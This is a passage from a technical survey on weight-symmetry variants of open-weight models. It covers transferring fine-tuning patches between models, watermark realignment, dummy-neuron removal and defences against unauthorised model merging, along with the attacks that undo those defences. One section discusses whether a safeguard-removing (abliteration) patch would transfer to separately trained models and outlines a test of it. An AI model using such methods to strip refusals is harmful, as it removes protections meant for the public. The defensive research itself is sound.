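*From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent method, ARIADNE, which fits a new patch for the second model instead of converting the numbers in the existing patch. ARIADNE runs the original and fine-tuned versions of the first model on some examples and records how fine-tuning changed the residual stream after each block. It rotates these changes into the second model's coordinates, then uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large weights, to find a patch that produces similar changes in the second model.

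Between CLIP models with different widths and numbers of layers, ARIADNE recovered 52 percent of the gain with ten batches of images and no labels. A version that uses labels to align the models recovered 61 percent. The version without labels took 53 seconds per task and the version with labels took 80 seconds, while THESEUS and BiCo took more than half an hour.

ARIADNE would also work on symmetry variants without anyone having to find the hidden transformation. Rinaldi and colleagues prove that rotating the first model's residual stream doesn't affect the result, because the alignment step cancels the rotation. The same reasoning applies to the second model. If a developer has rotated its residual stream, both the target changes and the fitted patch rotate with it. If the developer has reordered its neurons, the regression assigns the new weights in that order.

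### How far to trust the percentages

Results vary a lot between papers. Three of them transferred patches from CLIP ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, which has twice as many layers. The table shows the share of the fine-tuning gain that each method recovered.

| Method | THESEUS paper, 10 batches | BiCo paper, 100 images | ARIADNE paper, 10 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| THESEUS | 32% | 9% | 8% |
| BiCo | not tested | 47% | 15% |
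| ARIADNE | not tested | not tested | 52% |

Using the average that Son and colleagues report for the unpatched model would change BiCo's figure from 47 to 53 percent, but that average doesn't match their eight individual scores.

Each method did much better in the paper that introduced it than in later ones. The papers differ in how they handle the extra layers and how many examples they use, and the THESEUS paper tuned the strength of each patch. These differences may explain some of the gaps. It seems safest to conclude that the best current methods can recover between a tenth and three fifths of the gain, depending heavily on the setup, while reordering alone recovers almost none.

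### Separate training as a form of separation

A patch loses much of its effect when moved between separately trained models, even after careful conversion. If two copies differ only by an exact symmetry, a converted patch works as well as the original, so reordering the weights gives almost no separation once someone has matched the copies.

To train the copies separately, a developer would need a pretraining run for each one, whereas shuffling a model's weights takes seconds. The copies would also behave differently, so the developer would have to evaluate each one. This might be feasible for a handful of versions but not for one per recipient.

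The conversion methods need data, but a determined attacker could publish suitable examples along with the patch. ARIADNE also needs the attacker's fine-tuned model, but a recipient who has that model could use it directly, unless the second model has abilities that the first one lacks. Anyone with enough labelled examples can fine-tune the second model without a patch, though starting from a converted patch might make this faster. In one of the THESEUS experiments, models that started from a converted patch did as well after 50 training steps as ordinary fine-tuning did after 150.

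All these experiments measured useful skills, mostly image classification, and none tried to remove a model's safeguards. A patch that removes safeguards could be easier to transfer than these skills, since abliteration suppresses only a few directions in a model's activity and an attacker may not need the full effect. It could be harder to transfer if separately trained models refuse requests in different ways, or if an imperfect patch damages the abilities the attacker wants to use. Testing this would require transferring a patch that removes refusals from one language model to another that was trained separately, then measuring both harmful compliance and general ability.

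## Watermarking experiments: realigning copies after noise, fine-tuning and added neurons

Most experiments on undoing a deliberate reordering come from research on watermarks, hidden marks that let a developer prove ownership of a stolen model. A white-box watermark is stored in a network's weights or internal activity, so the owner needs access to these to check it. In an early method, published by Yusuke Uchida and colleagues in 2017, the owner multiplies some of a layer's weights by secret numbers and adds up the results. A positive sum stands for a 1 and a negative sum for a 0. Training adjusts the weights until the sums encode a secret message.

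Reordering the neurons scrambles the message. Suppose the owner reads one bit from the outgoing weights (2, −1, 5) of the earlier three-neuron network, using the secret numbers (1, 1, −1). The sum is 2 − 1 − 5 = −4, so the bit is 0. A thief can move the third neuron to the front without changing the network's behavior. The weights become (5, 2, −1) and the sum becomes 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, so the owner reads a 1.

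In watermarking research, the thief shuffles the neurons and the owner tries to restore their order. The technical problem is the same when the developer of an open-weight model shuffles the neurons and a recipient tries to undo it. Watermark researchers have also tested cases where the weights are altered after shuffling. Those tests are useful here because people often fine-tune or compress the copies they share.

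### How to identify a neuron

Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, proposed what they believed was the first remedy. The owner creates 160 images that each make every neuron in a layer output a value close to 0 or 2.5. A neuron's 160 outputs form a binary code that stays with it when someone shuffles the layer. The codes differ enough that the owner can still identify a neuron when up to 40 percent of the digits in its code are wrong.

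The alignment was 98.4 percent accurate for a shuffled layer of 128 neurons, compared with 1.0 percent when ordinary training images supplied the codes. Shuffling ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, made four kinds of watermark check fail every time. After alignment, the checks succeeded 95 to 99 percent of the time. If the thief had also fine-tuned the network, they succeeded 75 to 90 percent of the time with a version of the method designed for this case.

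*Find the Lady* compares cosine matching with simpler approaches. One sorted the neurons by the total size of their weights. In one layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, the smallest gap between two neurons' totals was only about 0.00001, so rounding the weights changed the sorted order before it affected the network's accuracy. Another approach used a single input designed to give every neuron a distinct output, but after 1 percent more training it put only 10 percent of the neurons in the right place. Using a separate input for each neuron worked reliably, but storing the inputs took more space than storing the model.

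Cosine similarity between weights worked much better, and it can distinguish neurons that seem interchangeable from their outputs. For example, two neurons in the VGG-16 layer had an output similarity of 1 on the inputs tested but a weight similarity of −0.02. The activation function had hidden the difference in their outputs.

### Recovery after noise, training and compression

*Find the Lady* tests this on nine networks, which classify images, label street scenes, detect objects or compress video. Each test shuffled the neurons in the second-to-last layer and then altered the weights. The table shows the percentage of neurons that cosine matching put back in the right place, with the network's error rate in brackets. Noise levels are relative to the spread of the layer's weights.

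| Change after shuffling | VGG-16, small photographs | ResNet-101, ImageNet | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | DeepLab-v3, street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (10.0%) | 100% (22.6%) | 100% (24.1%) | 100% (32.3%) |
| Noise as large as the weights | 100% (10.3%) | 100% (23.2%) | 100% (24.1%) | 100% (32.2%) |
| Noise 7 times as large | 99.9% (41.3%) | 39.5% (60.5%) | 99.6% (60.4%) | 41.0% (38.3%) |
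| 10% more training | 100% (9.9%) | 100% (22.5%) | 100% (24.1%) | 100% (29.6%) |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 100% (10.8%) | 100% (100.0%) | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (47.3%) |
| Zeroing 99% of the layer's weights | 99.9% (26.7%) | 78.8% (26.0%) | 95.4% (26.6%) | 90.2% (36.4%) |

Further training didn't displace any neurons in the nine networks. The training was fairly mild, since it continued the original task for at most a tenth of the original length. Zhang and Goldstein report strong results for language models that received trillions of tokens of extra training, but they mostly compared embedding tables. Their results therefore suggest that the residual stream keeps its coordinates, but are weaker evidence that the feed-forward neurons keep their positions.

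Rounding the weights also did little to hide the order of the neurons. At 4 bits, the algorithm still matched every neuron in seven of the nine networks, even though this crude form of quantisation made the ImageNet classifiers useless. Better quantisation methods change the weights less, so they should interfere even less with the matching.

Noise usually made a network much less accurate before it stopped the algorithm from recovering the order of the neurons. When the noise was twice as large as the weights, the error rate of MobileNetV3, a compact classifier, rose from 26 to 71 percent, but the algorithm still matched every neuron. DeepLab-v3 was an exception, because noise seven times as large as its weights stopped the algorithm from matching most of its neurons but raised its error rate by only six percentage points. When the noise was as large as the weights of YOLO-v5n, a small object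 detector, the algorithm failed to match a quarter of the neurons, but the error rate also rose from 49 to 79 percent. According to the theoretical noise threshold, less noise is needed to hide the order when each neuron has fewer weights, which may explain some of these differences.

Heavy pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, also caused some failures. With 99 percent of the layer's weights pruned, the algorithm misplaced about a fifth of ResNet-101's neurons, while the error rate rose by only 3.4 percentage points. ResNets have residual connections that carry the signal around a damaged layer. When the researchers pruned the whole network instead of one layer, the ResNets behaved much like the other networks.

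A developer might therefore be able to hide the order of a layer that the network barely needs, but this would give little protection if an attacker could make a patch for other layers instead. The results probably also understate what a recipient could recover, because the algorithm compares only incoming weights and matches each neuron separately. Comparing outgoing weights too and requiring a one-to-one pairing should correct some of the mistakes.

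Another weakness of cosine similarity is that it ignores the length of a neuron's row of weights. *Find the Lady* shows a network that stopped detecting a pedestrian after someone rescaled weights without compensating for it, although every neuron still matched perfectly. Comparing the lengths as well reveals the change.

### Copies with extra neurons

A thief can also add neurons that have no effect on the output. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, call these dummy neurons. Some have outgoing weights of zero, and others come from splitting a real neuron in two, as described earlier. A group of neurons with identical incoming weights also has no effect if their outgoing weights add to zero, as 3 and −3 do.

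Yan and colleagues then rescaled and shuffled the neurons to make the dummy neurons hard to spot. The resulting networks gave the same outputs as the originals, but nine published watermarking schemes did no better than chance on them.

Extra neurons would obstruct patches more crudely than reordering does, because a patch made for the original would have the wrong dimensions and the software would normally reject it. But the extra neurons take up memory and computing time. Adding 20 percent more feed-forward neurons to Llama 3.1 8B would add about 1.1 billion parameters, making the model 14 percent larger.

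#### Removing the extra neurons

Yan and colleagues also tried to reverse their own attack. They could remove the dummy neurons, but recovered the watermark only when they had the original watermarked model. In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed a more thorough method called CANON.

CANON runs test inputs through the altered network and records which inputs activate each neuron. It groups neurons that are activated by the same inputs, then checks whether their activity is proportional across those inputs. If so, it adds up their outgoing weights, adjusted for scale. If the total is zero for every layer they feed into, CANON deletes the group. Otherwise, it merges the group into one neuron.

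For example, suppose a thief splits a neuron with an outgoing weight of 5. One part keeps the original incoming weights and has an outgoing weight of 2. The other has doubled incoming weights, so it is twice as active, and an outgoing weight of 1.5. CANON finds the ratio of 2 and calculates 2 + 2 × 1.5 = 5, which restores the original neuron. If two neurons have equal activity and outgoing weights of 3 and −3, the total is 0, so CANON deletes both.

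Jiang and colleagues tested CANON on four convolutional networks they had trained to recognise handwritten digits (ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet). They used nine watermarking schemes and added 20 or 50 percent more neurons, sometimes mixing several kinds of dummy neuron. They also shuffled some neurons and rescaled them by factors between 0.6 and 1.4. CANON usually took around 10 seconds and mostly stayed under a minute. It didn't reduce accuracy, and it did not change the structure of unaltered ResNet-18 networks.

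They report 100 percent recovery and describe CANON as working without the original model. CANON can remove the extra neurons without the original, but the 100 percent figure comes from a check that matches the remaining neurons to those of the clean original. Without this check, most watermark scores stayed close to 0.5, about what guessing would give. On ResNet-18, for instance, Uchida's watermark scored between 0.43 and 0.60. The RIGA watermark was an exception, with scores of about 0.90 to 0.99. The low scores probably occurred because the remaining neurons were still out of order. A recipient who wants to apply a patch made for a reference model has that model and can use it for the final matching step.

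CANON also doesn't carry its changes through attention or LayerNorm, because these operations mix the neurons' values. The experiments don't include a transformer. But a transformer's feed-forward block has no attention or normalisation between its neurons and their outgoing weights, so the same approach should work one block at a time.

The gated blocks in Llama-style models would need a modified test. A developer could split a SwiGLU neuron with up row $u$ into two neurons with up rows $u+r$ and $u-r$, for any vector $r$, and give each the original's outgoing weights, halved. The changes cancel in the output, but the two neurons' activations aren't proportional, so CANON would fail to merge them. Both keep the original gate row, though, so a recipient could find them by looking for repeated gate rows.

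#### Matching by activity

A recipient with a reference model may not need to remove extra neurons. In *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) tested this on spiking networks, whose neurons send out a pulse when their accumulated input reaches a threshold. Their watermark gives particular neurons secret states, so the owner has to know where those neurons are.

The researchers shuffled all 128 channels (the spiking network's neurons) in a small language model. Reading the watermark at the old positions then gave the wrong value for 44 percent of the bits. They ran ordinary inputs through the shuffled network and the original release, and paired the channels that responded most similarly. This took about 13 seconds and recovered every bit. The matching also worked after further training and the removal of up to 90 percent of the weights, with at most 3.1 percent of the bits wrong.

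In another test, Riaño and colleagues duplicated every channel, divided the outgoing weights between the two copies, and shuffled all 256 channels. Matching them to the 128 original channels again recovered the whole watermark. As a control, they tried to align an unrelated model, but 53 percent of the bits were wrong, so the search alone doesn't explain the successful matches.

They repeated the shuffling test on SpikeGPT, which has 215 million parameters. They had embedded 20 different watermarks in separate copies, and none passed the ownership check after shuffling. After realignment all 20 passed, with as many correct bits on average as before the shuffling.

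### Giving every copy its own identity

Fernandez and colleagues came closest to the scheme in question, because they gave each recipient a different symmetry variant of a transformer. They wanted to identify who had leaked a copy, rather than to stop patches from working on other copies. The developer prepares 256 random versions of each change, such as 256 orders for the neurons in one layer, and uses one byte of the recipient's identity number to choose between them. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 32 layers, reordering the heads and feed-forward neurons stores 64 bytes. Also rotating the queries and keys and rescaling the normalisation layers brings the total to 160 bytes.

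The developer identifies a leaked copy by applying all 256 versions of each change to the original weights and picking the closest match. This takes about 20 minutes with the full matrices. Every byte remained readable after fine-tuning for three passes through a dataset, or after setting half the weights to zero. After rounding the weights to 3 bits, at least 99.4 percent of the bytes remained readable when the developer used the full matrices.

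These results suggest that the developer's changes remain recognisable in a language model after ordinary processing. However, the fine-tuning result comes from a single model. Picking one of 256 known orders is also much easier than recovering an unknown order, which a recipient who wants to convert patches has to do.

#### Whether combining several changes makes removal harder

Fernandez and colleagues argue that combining reorderings, rotations and rescalings makes the identity harder to remove, because if a recipient disturbs only one of them, the others still carry the mark. They also expect a group of recipients to have trouble working out the changes by comparing their copies, because the weights differ a lot and only the developer knows the order in which it applied the changes. They didn't test either kind of attack.

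Not knowing the order of operations shouldn't be much of an obstacle, because only the combined effect matters. For example, swapping the weights (2, 4) and then multiplying the first one by 10 gives (40, 2). Multiplying the second weight by 10 and then swapping gives the same result, so a recipient can undo either sequence without knowing which one the developer used.

Two recipients could also undo the changes in the LLaMA experiment one at a time with the methods already described, without searching through all the combinations. Once they have absorbed the normalisation scales and matched the neurons and heads, they only need to compare the query matrices of each matched pair of heads to find the rotation angles. Combining the changes therefore makes a program that undoes them harder to write, but probably not much harder to use.

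Erasing the identity is even easier, because a recipient can apply new random changes without finding the old ones. Fernandez and colleagues concede that someone who knows the method can do this without any loss. The developer would still recognise the model as an unauthorised copy, but wouldn't know who had leaked it.

### Recognising a disguised copy without aligning it

Like *SELF*, several newer methods identify related models without aligning them. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each layer's query and key matrices together, and likewise its value and output matrices, which cancels any change of basis inside the attention heads. Its method, GhostSpec, compares the products' singular values, which also stay the same if the developer rotates the residual stream. Wang and colleagues transformed the attention weights of Llama-2-7B without changing its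 outputs. A method that compared weights more directly gave the altered copy a similarity of 0.60 to the original, while one version of GhostSpec gave it 1.00. The same version gave Qwen2.5-7B, an unrelated model, 0.29. GhostSpec also scored 1.00 after they shuffled the feed-forward neurons, but this was a weak test because GhostSpec uses only the attention weights.

Some symmetries do not cancel in these products. If a developer changes the normalisation scales and compensates in the query and key matrices, the product of those two matrices changes. Multiplying the scales back in removes this change.

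*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tests several methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B after reordering the feed-forward neurons, the attention units, the residual stream, or all three. Direct weight comparison became much less reliable, especially when the residual stream was reordered. Methods based on quantities that don't depend on order remained stable, including when all three were reordered.

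Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, compare neuron activity instead of weights. They run the same ten passages of text through two models, find groups of neurons that tend to become active together, and compare how the groups' activity rises and falls. The best-matching groups in Llama-2-7B and its chat version had a correlation of 0.95. Shuffling the neurons doesn't change which ones become active together, and the method can also compare models of different sizes.

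If a developer didn't say which public model a copy came from, the recipient could score the copy's similarity to several candidates and then align it to the most similar one. Zhang and Goldstein's method can do both the scoring and the alignment. It classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting related language models, but none of the models there had been deliberately disguised inside their attention heads.

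## Tests of shuffled weights as protection for released models

Research on unauthorised model merging comes closest to directly testing shuffled weights as a protection. When a developer fine-tunes a public base model and releases the result, someone else, known in this research as a free-rider, can merge it with their own model and get both sets of skills without any training. Since 2025, researchers have proposed that developers reorder, rescale or rotate the weights before release, so that the model works normally but merging fails.

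Like the recipient of a symmetry variant, the free-rider can read all the released weights and compare them with the base model. But the developer releases the same altered copy to everybody, and this copy differs from the base model by its fine-tuning as well as by the hidden change. The motive for protecting the model is usually commercial, although Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, also hope to stop people from merging a harmful model into a safe one.

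### Why merging needs shared coordinates

Most merging methods build on task arithmetic. The free-rider subtracts the base model from each fine-tuned model to get its task vector, then adds a fraction $\lambda$ of every task vector to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda(\tau_1+\tau_2+\dots+\tau_n).$$

Models fine-tuned from the same base stay close to it, so there is usually little or no loss barrier between them, and their task vectors don't interfere much. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) reports nearly 30,000 merged models on Hugging Face.

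Reordering the neurons makes the subtraction give the wrong task vector. In the earlier three-neuron example, one training step changed the outgoing weights from (2, −1, 5) to (2.2, −0.7, 5), so the task vector is (0.2, 0.3, 0). If the developer moves the third neuron to the front before release, the free-rider sees (5, 2.2, −0.7) and calculates a task vector of (3, 3.2, −5.7). This is about 20 times as long as the real one, and nearly all of it comes from the changed positions of the base weights. Adding it to the base damages the base, so the merged model loses the other models' skills too.

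### PaRaMS

Wei and colleagues' method, PaRaMS, reorders the feed-forward neurons and rescales the attention weights. For each layer, it chooses the neuron order that puts the weights as far as possible from those of the base model, rather than a random order. This is the assignment problem from weight matching, except that PaRaMS minimizes the total dot product instead of maximizing it. Comparing the three-neuron network with itself gives a total of 52 in the original order and an average of 16 over all six orders. Swapping the second and third neurons gives the lowest total, −13, so PaRaMS would choose that swap.

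This choice makes sense for a developer who releases a single copy. It wouldn't help a developer who wants a different copy for each recipient, because a layer normally has only one order that is farthest from the base.

In the attention heads, PaRaMS multiplies each query coordinate by a random factor and divides the matching key coordinate by that factor. It rescales the values and the output matrix in the same way.

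Wei and colleagues tested PaRaMS on image classifiers made from CLIP. Merging a classifier of car models with one for aerial scenes gave 70.3 percent accuracy on cars and 94.2 percent on scenes. When they applied PaRaMS to the car classifier first, the merged model scored 0.5 percent on cars and 2.1 percent on scenes. With PaRaMS, merged image generators produced little but noise, and a merged Llama 2 model's accuracy at classifying emotions fell from 97.6 to 21.4 percent. Reordering or rescaling the weights alone worked almost as well as doing both. In one test, merged accuracy was 5.9 percent with reordering, 10.9 percent with rescaling and 5.0 percent with both.

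PaRaMS was less effective for low-rank adapters, where it could only rescale the two thin matrices. Accuracy on emotions fell from 96.1 to 52.7 percent, and even this drop depends on the free-rider merging the thin matrices separately. The scaling factors cancel when the two matrices are multiplied, so merging the products instead would avoid the drop.

#### The authors' own attacks

Wei and colleagues also tried to undo PaRaMS. An attacker who knows the method and has the base model can search for the neuron order that minimises the distance to the base, and estimate the attention factors in a similar way. In a test with a protected house-number classifier and six other models, merged accuracy was 84.1 percent without PaRaMS, 7.1 percent with it, and 80.3 percent after the attack.

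A proposed remedy is to set a random tenth of the weights to zero after applying PaRaMS. This reduced the classifier's own accuracy from 97.5 to 96.3 percent, and merged accuracy after the attack fell to 64.4 percent. But exact zeros are very rare among trained weights, so an attacker could probably spot them and fill in the base model's values after the alignment.

Distillation also got around the remedy. The attacker used the protected model to label new images, fine-tuned the base model on those labels and merged the result, which scored 82.3 percent. For the smallest network, this took 3.8 hours, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues conclude that a sensible free-rider would rather train a new model, although that requires labelled data.

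### MergeLock and MergeBarrier

Wang and colleagues object that the PaRaMS reordering is easy to reverse, because a free-rider can run the same solver with "maximise" changed to "minimise". Their own method, MergeLock, leaves the feed-forward neurons alone and changes only the attention heads, where a developer can use any invertible matrix. It makes each matrix by multiplying a random matrix, a permutation and a set of scaling factors. The developer could give these matrices to authorised users as a key, so that they can still merge the model.

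MergeLock moves the weights much farther than PaRaMS does. In one classifier, the query and key weights were on average 0.3 from the base after ordinary fine-tuning, 20.1 after PaRaMS and 270.3 after MergeLock. But distance is a poor measure of security, because multiplying all the query weights by 1,000 also moves them very far, and dividing by 1,000 reverses it.

Wang and colleagues compared PaRaMS and MergeLock by merging eight classifiers in pairs. Merged accuracy averaged 85.1 percent without protection. PaRaMS reduced it to 10.2 percent, but alignment restored it to 84.9 percent. With MergeLock, accuracy was 5.7 percent before alignment and only 10.9 percent after. This was too weak a test of MergeLock, because the alignment could only rotate the weights, while MergeLock also stretches and skews them. Alignment by ordinary least squares would not be limited to rotations.

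Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) proposed a third method, MergeBarrier, in *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*. It transforms the queries and keys with an orthogonal matrix chosen to push a merged model far from the original. In the feed-forward layers, it replaces the activation function with a polynomial approximation and publishes the polynomial's coefficients instead of the outgoing weights. This replacement is not an exact symmetry, but the models lost less than one percentage point on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and programming.

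Li and colleagues tested MergeBarrier on models made from Llama 2 13B. A merge of a general model and an unprotected mathematics model solved 62.2 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The merged model solved none when MergeBarrier protected the mathematics model, and 59.6 percent when PaRaMS protected it and the attacker used the base model to undo PaRaMS's changes. The comparison seems uneven, because the attacker apparently didn't try to undo MergeBarrier's change to the attention weights.

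#### Whether the polynomial hides the weights

Li and colleagues argue that recovering the feed-forward weights would amount to solving "learning with errors", a cryptography problem of finding secret numbers from many slightly wrong equations. They call the problem NP-hard, but cryptographers only conjecture that it is hard. The conjecture also concerns arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. In ordinary arithmetic, least squares can average out the errors.

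Their formula also seems to reveal much about the fine-tuned weights. Each set of coefficients is the original outgoing weights with every neuron's weights multiplied by one number. Suppose a neuron's fine-tuned outgoing weights are (3, 4) and the number is 0.5, so the developer publishes (1.5, 2). If the base model's weights are (3.1, 3.9), the factor that best scales them to the published weights is about 0.502. Dividing the published weights by this factor gives (2.99, 3.99), much closer to the fine-tuned weights than the base weights are.

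The formulas in PaRaMS and MergeBarrier also leave out rotary position encoding, which Llama models use, so most of the changes they allow would alter a Llama model's outputs. Using only the changes that rotary encoding permits leaves an attacker fewer unknown numbers to estimate.

### The Anchor-Guided Attack

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, built an attack for a free-rider who doesn't know whether the developer used a defence, or which one. The attack relies on how little fine-tuning changes the weights. In the models they measured, the task vector (the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights) was typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the base weights. If the developer multiplies the fine-tuned weights by a secret matrix $P$, the released weights are therefore almost the same as the base weights multiplied by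 $P$. The attacker can estimate how to undo $P$ by fitting the released weights to the base weights.

For attention, the attack uses least squares. With $W'$ for a released matrix and $W_{\text{base}}$ for the matching one in the base, it finds the matrix $T$ that minimises

$$\|W'T-W_{\text{base}}\|^2,$$

and uses $W'T$ as the recovered weights. It solves this separately for the queries, keys, values and outputs, so the attacker doesn't need to know which of them the developer changed together. For the feed-forward neurons, it uses cosine similarity and the Hungarian algorithm.

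Guo and colleagues merged eight image classifiers, defending each one in turn, and measured accuracy on the defended classifier's task. For the language model Qwen2-7B, they averaged scores for instruction-following, mathematics and programming. The table shows the merged models' scores before and after the attack.

| Defence | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.23 | 84.58 | 49.10 |
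| PaRaMS | 5.49 → 66.39 | 6.05 → 82.72 | 3.08 → 48.93 |
| PaRaMS with zeroed weights | 5.50 → 64.98 | 5.76 → 81.99 | 3.07 → 47.79 |
| MergeLock | 5.10 → 66.39 | 4.27 → 82.72 | 2.26 → 49.01 |
| MergeBarrier | 29.32 → 60.80 | 7.00 → 80.05 | 15.80 → 47.09 |

The attack almost completely defeated PaRaMS and MergeLock. The results were similar with two newer merging methods. With one of them, MergeLock reduced accuracy on ViT-B/32 from 79.16 to 4.85 percent, and the attack restored it to 78.36 percent.

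MergeBarrier held up somewhat better because Guo and colleagues didn't try to recover its feed-forward weights. They replaced those layers with the base model's, which discarded whatever those layers had learned in fine-tuning. An attacker who estimated the missing factors, as in the example above, might do better.

Combining the defences added almost no protection. PaRaMS and MergeLock together gave 66.39 percent after the attack, the same as either one alone. All three together gave 60.66 percent, compared with 60.80 percent for MergeBarrier alone. These results support the earlier argument that a recipient can undo combined changes one at a time.

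The attack doesn't harm unprotected models either. Guo and colleagues ran it on ordinary fine-tuned classifiers, and their average accuracy stayed at 88.81 percent. They have published their code. A merging program could therefore align every model as a routine first step, and its users would never notice the defence.

### When neuron matching is exact

Guo and colleagues also prove a condition under which the neuron matching makes no mistakes. Let $\delta_{\min}$ be the smallest distance between the base weights of a layer and any reordered version of them. The matching is exact if

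$$\|\tau\|<\tfrac12\,\delta_{\min}.$$

The fine-tuned weights are $\|\tau\|$ away from the base in the correct order and, by the triangle inequality, at least $\delta_{\min}-\|\tau\|$ away in any wrong order. If the condition holds, every wrong order is farther from the base than the correct one.

In the three-neuron network, the first and third neurons are the most similar. Swapping them moves the weights by $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3, so fine-tuning that changes the weights by less than half that distance, about 3.2, can't cause a matching mistake. The training step in the example changed them by 0.36.

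The proof uses distance and the attack uses cosine similarity, which can give slightly different results unless all the neurons' rows have the same length. The condition is also far stricter than necessary in a large layer, because $\delta_{\min}$ usually depends on just two neurons while $\|\tau\|$ adds up the changes to all of them. For 14,336 unrelated neurons of equal length, the condition fails once fine-tuning changes the weights by more than about 0.8 percent of their total size. Fine-tuning can exceed that limit without putting any neuron in the wrong place. In the watermarking experiments, cosine matching usually still worked with noise as large as the weights.

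For two variants of the same model, $\tau$ is zero, so the condition holds unless two neurons are identical.

### How much fine-tuning the attention step recovers

The proof for attention is weaker. Guo and colleagues show that the recovered weights differ from the true fine-tuned weights by at most $\|\tau\|$. But an attacker who ignored the released attention weights and used the base model's would have an error of exactly $\|\tau\|$, so the bound alone doesn't show that the attack recovers any fine-tuning.

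How much of the fine-tuning the attack recovers depends on the shape of the matrix. For example, a head might have a single coordinate that reads from a residual stream of two numbers. Its base weights are (10, 0), fine-tuning changes them to (10.3, 0.4), and the developer doubles them to (20.6, 0.8). The factor that best fits the doubled weights to the base weights is about 0.485, which gives (9.98, 0.39). The attack has recovered nearly all of the change in the second weight but none of the change in the first. If the stream had only one number, the attack would turn 20.6 back into exactly 10 and lose the fine-tuning.

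In general, the fit can reproduce the base weights exactly when the matrix is square, but not when it is tall and narrow. In ViT-B/32, the query matrix for one head is 768 by 64. Fitting each head separately would lose only the part of the fine-tuning that lies within the 64 directions the head already uses. If fine-tuning had no preferred direction, that part would be about a twelfth of its squared size. But the matrix for all 12 heads together is 768 by 768, so fitting it as a whole would return the base weights. The paper's formulas don't specify whether the attack fits the heads separately or together.

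The merged scores don't settle the question, because a merged model can lose much of its fine-tuning and still score well. When Li and colleagues applied their defence only to the feed-forward layers and the attacker reset those layers to the base model's weights, the average merged score fell by just 13 percent. A merged model might therefore score close to an unprotected one even with the base model's attention weights.

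The attack does seem to recover fine-tuning in the attention layers. Used on their own, the classifiers protected with PaRaMS or MergeLock averaged 88.80 percent after the attack, compared with 88.81 percent for the originals. That seems unlikely if the attack had removed everything their attention layers had learned.

In the MergeBarrier result on ViT-L/14, the attacker had reset the feed-forward layers, and the merged model still scored 78.2 percent on traffic signs, compared with 50.6 percent for the base model. The other seven classifiers recognise things like cars, digits and textures, so they probably didn't supply most of that gain. Some of it may have come from smaller parts of the model that the defence doesn't change. A clearer test would deliberately reset the attention weights to the base and compare the merged scores.

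An attacker can avoid the problem by fitting one matrix to a head's queries and applying its inverse transpose to the keys. The two changes cancel, so the modified model computes exactly what the released model does and keeps all of its fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues' attack on PaRaMS treats the keys this way.

None of this matters when the two copies are variants of the same model, because there is no fine-tuning for the fit to lose. The fit recovers the other copy's weights to within rounding error.

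### Defences that change the fine-tuning

Some researchers have tried changing how the model is fine-tuned so that a free-rider can't merge it even after alignment. MergeGuard, from *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), first fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights to spread the new skill over many weights. It then subtracts part of the task vector from selected weights. With the paper's settings, this step amounts to resetting about 9 percent of the weights to their base values.

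MergeGuard changes the model's outputs slightly and doesn't use a symmetry. On ViT-L/14, Chen and colleagues found that it reduced average accuracy after merging from 84.5 to 40.3 percent. They report that it works better than PaRaMS, which left average accuracy at 63.4 percent in their tests. But Guo and colleagues measured only 6.05 percent for PaRaMS with the same network and merging method, so the comparison may not be reliable.

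Guo and colleagues' own remedy, Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning (ARF), makes the task vector larger. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty for each attention matrix that is too close to the base:

$$\max\big(0,\;\rho\,\|W_{\text{base}}\|-\|W-W_{\text{base}}\|\big).$$

The paper prints "min" instead of "max", but "min" would start pushing a matrix away only after it had already moved far enough. With $\rho=0.05$, a matrix of size 100 has to move by at least 5, whereas ordinary fine-tuning typically moves it by 0.1 to 1. The developer then multiplies the attention weights by secret invertible matrices, as in MergeLock. The table shows the results for ViT-B/32.

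| Defence | Merged accuracy | Merged accuracy after the attack | Accuracy when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.23 | – | 88.81 |
| MergeLock | 5.10 | 66.39 | unchanged |
| MergeGuard | 33.97 | 50.56 | 86.31 |
| ARF | 4.63 | 27.42 | 88.11 |

ARF is the only one of these defences that kept merged accuracy low after the attack, and it lowered the classifiers' own accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. It isn't clear why it works. The larger task vector makes the secret matrices harder to estimate, but it might also ruin a merge even when the weights are in the right coordinates, because the free-rider adds the extra displacement to the base along with the useful changes. Guo and colleagues always tested ARF together with the secret matrices, so their results don't separate the two explanations.

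ARF doesn't protect the feed-forward neurons. It moves only the attention weights away from the base model's, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that adding distance wouldn't help elsewhere, because cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of a neuron's row of weights. An attacker could still match the neurons to the base model's and convert any patch that changes only the feed-forward layers.

ARF also would not separate different copies of the same fine-tuned model. If a developer fine-tunes a model with ARF once and gives each recipient a copy with different secret matrices, all the copies have changed from the base in the same way and differ only in those matrices. Two recipients who compare their copies can then recover these differences exactly with least squares.

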